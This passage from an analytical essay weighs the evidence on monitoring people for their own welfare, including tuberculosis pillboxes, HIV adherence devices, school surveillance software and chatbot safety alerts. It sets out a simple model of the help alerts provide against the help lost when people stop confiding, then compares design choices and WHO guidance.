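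| Therapists' duty to warn | Poor, by the profession's own account | Possibly more homicides, on fragile evidence | Worse if the therapist gave no notice, according to therapists |
| Telling parents about clinic visits | Not a prediction | No large rise in Texan pregnancies | Many girls said they would stay away |
| School software | Unknown, with two-thirds of alerts nonissues in one district | Fewer suicides in one study, cause doubtful | Individual accounts only |
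| ChatGPT alerts | Missed alerts in tests, false alarms unknown | No evidence | No evidence |

The good evidence is for the less intrusive systems. Researchers have randomised thousands of tuberculosis patients to devices that record almost nothing about them except whether a lid moved. School and chatbot systems scan people's private writing, and there seems to be no randomised trial of either.

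### Where monitoring backfired and where people liked it

None of these studies firmly establishes that a monitoring scheme left people worse off overall. There is better evidence that people avoided help because a report might follow. A Bolivian patient stayed away from the clinic after one missed day, and girls in Wisconsin said they would put off tests for infections. Some tuberculosis patients gave false addresses. Madden and colleagues quote an Ethiopian health worker who explained that some patients' families did not know about the illness.

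All these people feared what someone would do with the information, and all of them could withhold it. Some, like the Wisconsin girls, also withheld things that nobody planned to report, perhaps because they couldn't tell what the rule covered.

People welcomed monitoring most clearly when they already wanted to do what it checked. Campbell, Eyal and colleagues (2018), in *Ugandan Study Participants Experience Electronic Monitoring of Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence*, interviewed 60 people with HIV who used electronic monitors. Some said the monitor was "forcing" them to take their medicine, but nobody rejected it for that reason, because taking the medicine was their own goal. Few said it changed other parts of their lives.

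Other African studies also found little worry about monitoring. *Acceptability of a Digital Adherence Tool Among Patients With Tuberculosis* reports that 85 of 100 Tanzanian pillbox users did not worry about remote monitoring, and one man said his wife now told him when a dose was due. In *Acceptability and feasibility of long-term, real-time electronic adherence monitoring*, Kenyan women aged 18 to 24 who took pills to prevent HIV reported few worries over two years, although about half had not told anyone about the pills and 16% had recently suffered violence from a partner. But all these people had joined a study that used the monitor, and anyone who strongly disliked the idea had probably declined to take part.

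Monitoring is also easier to like when it applies to someone else. A digital pill contains a sensor that reports when a person has swallowed it. According to *Acceptability of and Willingness to Take Digital Pills*, some survey respondents who refused such pills for themselves thought they would be useful for prisoners or people with mental disorders. Support from parents, teachers or officials is therefore a poor guide to how pupils or patients will react.

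### Which explanation fits

Inaccuracy doesn't explain the disappointing results well. The Chinese pillbox performed well against urine tests in an earlier study, yet it didn't improve treatment outcomes when Liu and colleagues tested it in a large trial. 99DOTS was wrong about many patients, but the Ugandans surveyed still felt closer to their health workers. For a girl who is afraid of her parents, an accurate report is more harmful than an inaccurate one.

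Accuracy matters more for how staff treat people. One Ethiopian patient quoted by Madden and colleagues had to go to the clinic to explain that the network at home was down and that a text about a missed dose was therefore wrong. More accurate monitoring need not be more intrusive. An ethical framework, *mHealth for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence*, rates testing for traces of the drug as both the most accurate and the least intrusive way to check on patients, since a urine test allows more privacy.

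Choice seems to affect how people feel more than whether they recover. Family observers, many of them chosen by the patients, achieved about the same cure rates as health workers. Liu and colleagues also describe a Peruvian trial in which an unopened box triggered a text to the patient, then to a relative or supporter the patient had named. Treatment succeeded for 48 of the 49 patients who stayed with the scheme, compared with 45 of 53 in ordinary care. But this comparison excluded four patients who had left the scheme, two of them because of suspected misuse of the monitor, and leaving out people who may have misused a monitor is bound to make it look more effective. When the analysis included all four, the advantage was no longer clear (risk ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.27).

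Fear of punishment best explains concealment, if "punishment" includes anything the watched person dreads, even a well-meant home visit. But fear can't explain why outcomes stayed the same for the many patients who seem to have been content with their pillbox.

How the recipient acts on a report explains more about outcomes. Liu and colleagues summarise a Kenyan trial in which patients confirmed each dose by phone and got weekly motivational messages. If a patient didn't confirm, the research team sent messages and then called, and the clinic was told about anyone silent for more than two days. Poor outcomes fell by 68% (95% interval 50% to 79%), entirely because fewer patients lost contact with the clinic. In China, where follow-up was much weaker, loss of contact hardly changed. The comparison suggests that follow-up matters, though the Kenyan messages may have helped whether or not anyone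 was monitoring the replies.

Tanzania's result doesn't fit this explanation well. The country had by far the most home visits in the five-country trials but the least favourable estimate for poor outcomes. The tools may have added little contact there because visits were already routine, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that more visits always help.

Finally, people may like a monitor because it replaced something more burdensome. Most of the New York patients who tried both methods chose video over meeting a health worker. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation notes that ordinary care in its four-country trials typically meant DOT at home or in a clinic. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that patients may prefer digital tools to traditional DOT. School software doesn't relieve pupils of a similar burden, so its makers can't cite the tuberculosis patients' approval in its favor.

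### A model of help gained and lost

Even a monitor that finds people in trouble can reduce the number who get help, if enough of them stop asking for it. A simple model shows when this happens. It considers only people who are in trouble and uses five quantities:

- d is the share who would tell someone if there were no monitoring.
- c is the share of those people who stop telling anyone because of the monitoring.
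- s is the chance that the monitor catches someone who doesn't tell.
- h_d is the chance that telling someone leads to help.
- h_a is the chance that an alert leads to help.

Without monitoring, the share who get help is d × h_d. With monitoring, the share who still tell someone is d(1 − c), and the share who don't is 1 − d(1 − c). The monitor catches a fraction s of the second group. The total share who get help is then:

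d(1 − c) × h_d + h_a × s × [1 − d(1 − c)]

Subtracting d × h_d gives the change. Monitoring helps more people only if

h_a × s × [1 − d(1 − c)] > c × d × h_d

The left side is the help that comes from alerts. The right side is the help lost because people went quiet.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 40% of people in trouble would tell someone (d = 0.4), the monitor catches 30% of the rest (s = 0.3), half of alerts lead to help (h_a = 0.5) and 80% of disclosures do (h_d = 0.8). If a quarter of the people who would have spoken up stop doing so, the left side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08, a gain of 0.025. If half of them stop, the figures are 0.12 and 0.16, a loss of 0.04. For 1,000 people in trouble, that means:

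| | No monitoring | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tell someone | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Get help after telling | 320 | 240 | 160 |
| Caught by the monitor | 0 | 210 | 240 |
| Get help after an alert | 0 | 105 | 120 |
| Get help in total | 320 | 345 | 280 |

The monitor catches more people in the last column than in the middle one, although fewer people get help. A school or company that counted correct alerts would conclude that its system was doing better. With these numbers, monitoring stops being worthwhile when c passes about 0.35.

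Detection and response enter the model only as a product, h_a × s, so a 10% improvement in either has the same effect. A school could therefore compare the cost of better software with that of a counsellor who makes alerts more useful. The counsellor may also give more help to pupils who come forward on their own.

The case for monitoring is strongest where few people would speak up anyway. If h_a × s is larger than d × h_d, monitoring is still a net benefit even if everyone who would have spoken up stays silent. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true when fewer than about 19% of people in trouble would tell someone.

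The model leaves out false alarms, which weaken the case for monitoring, and deterrence, which strengthens it when the prospect of an alert keeps someone from getting into trouble. It also treats s as fixed, although a pupil who stops confiding in a teacher may also stop typing on a school laptop. If s fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in the first example, the gain would become a loss of 0.01.

Nobody has measured c in any of these cases. The Wisconsin survey comes nearest, but it recorded only intentions.

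### Design choices and their costs

When the danger is mainly to the watched person, it makes sense to let that person choose who gets the report. An alert in Durham outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. However, a chosen friend may be untrained, asleep or too loyal to act.

People should also know about the monitoring before it starts and, if there is time, be told about a particular report before it goes out. Therapists who had discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported less damage than those who had not. However, some people will hold back once they know the rule, and advance notice of a report is dangerous if it gives someone planning violence time to disappear.

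A mild first response limits the damage from false alarms. Most alerts in the Shenzhen test called for no more than a friendly question. But escalating gradually can delay help for someone in immediate danger, so staff need permission to skip steps.

Before installing a monitor, a clinic or school needs to know who will answer the alerts and what help that person can offer. In the Chinese trial, patients received little of the extra care they were promised. Providing that help is probably the most expensive design choice, since it means paying people. Madden and colleagues suggest saving time by checking some patients' records less often and concentrating on those who need it most. That is sensible, but the patients chosen for closer monitoring may conclude that the clinic expects them to fail.

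Deleting material quickly protects people if someone gets into the files, as reporters did in Vancouver. It may also reassure people, though it didn't bring uploads back in Shenzhen. But deletion also destroys evidence of a monitor's mistakes, which the photography pupils in Lawrence needed to clear themselves. Keeping material for a short appeal period, and letting auditors keep a small sample with people's agreement, would preserve some protection against both exposure and mistakes.

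Keeping help separate from punishment is hard. In Schlund and Zitek's imagined sales job, people felt freer under an algorithm meant to help them improve than under one that evaluated them. A clinic could offer something similar by keeping missed doses out of any decision about detention. But a school in Tennessee can't promise to keep a threat of mass violence from the police, because state law requires the school to report it. An institution that does promise to keep help and punishment separate gives up evidence it may want when someone is a danger to others.

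An opt-out lets people refuse monitoring without losing the help. About 8% of patients in the Chinese trial gave up their pillbox, and the share was similar whether or not the box rang. Those who opt out may be the ones struggling most, so a clinic has to offer them other support, which takes staff time.

Whoever runs a monitoring system should judge it by what happens to the people it monitors, because they can do badly even when its readings look good. In the urban areas of the Chinese trial, 21% of patients with the alarm and monthly review had a poor outcome or a recurrence, compared with 11% of the others (risk ratio 1.74, 95% interval 1.02 to 2.98). The difference may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues compared many subgroups and only six urban areas took part, but nobody would have noticed it from the pillbox record alone. Measuring outcomes is slow and expensive. The Chinese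 trial followed patients for 18 months, and a school would also need anonymous surveys to learn how many pupils had stopped confiding in staff.

### How published guidance compares

WHO's *Ethics guidance for the implementation of the End TB strategy* (2017) supports several of these choices. WHO accepts DOT only as part of patient-centred care that includes information, psychological support and practical help such as food or transport. It tells programmes not to enforce DOT, and says patients should choose who observes them and where. At the start of treatment, staff should explain that they may contact patients who miss appointments and, where possible, let patients choose how. Staff should not visit in a vehicle that neighbours can link to the tuberculosis programme.

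WHO also proposes "digital proportionality", which means collecting no more information than a programme needs. A pillbox comes much closer to that standard than software that reads everything a pupil types. When many patients miss doses, WHO takes it as a sign that the health system has failed them.

The guidance doesn't fully separate help from penalty. If every attempt at support fails and a patient is still infectious, WHO allows involuntary isolation, but never forced treatment. A patient who knows this has a reason to hide missed doses, even though WHO doesn't intend isolation as a punishment. *mHealth for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* warns that financial penalties for missed doses, and even very large rewards for taking them, can become coercive.

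In *Ethical Questions in Medical Electronic Adherence Monitoring* (2015), Campbell, Eyal and colleagues suggest that patients opt in to using electronic devices that track whether they take their medicine. They compare this to a Ulysses contract, in which people limit their own future freedom. Trusted Contact works in much the same way. The researchers admit that some patients, such as those who need medicine to keep a transplanted organ, may have no real choice. They also suggest using the same devices for ordinary conditions such as high blood pressure, so that owning one doesn't reveal that someone has HIV.

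Two of their other proposals fit less well with the evidence. To protect privacy, they would let someone who has no contact with the patient review the data, but that reviewer couldn't ask the patient what happened, a difficulty OpenAI's reviewers also face. They also count home visits as low-intensity responses, along with text messages, although some tuberculosis patients went out of their way to avoid the visits.

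Campbell and colleagues argue that a slight loss of trust may be worth accepting if better adherence prevents serious harm, such as drug-resistant HIV. That is reasonable in the model above as long as c is small. If many patients stop telling staff about side effects or missed doses, the clinic loses information that a pillbox can't supply.
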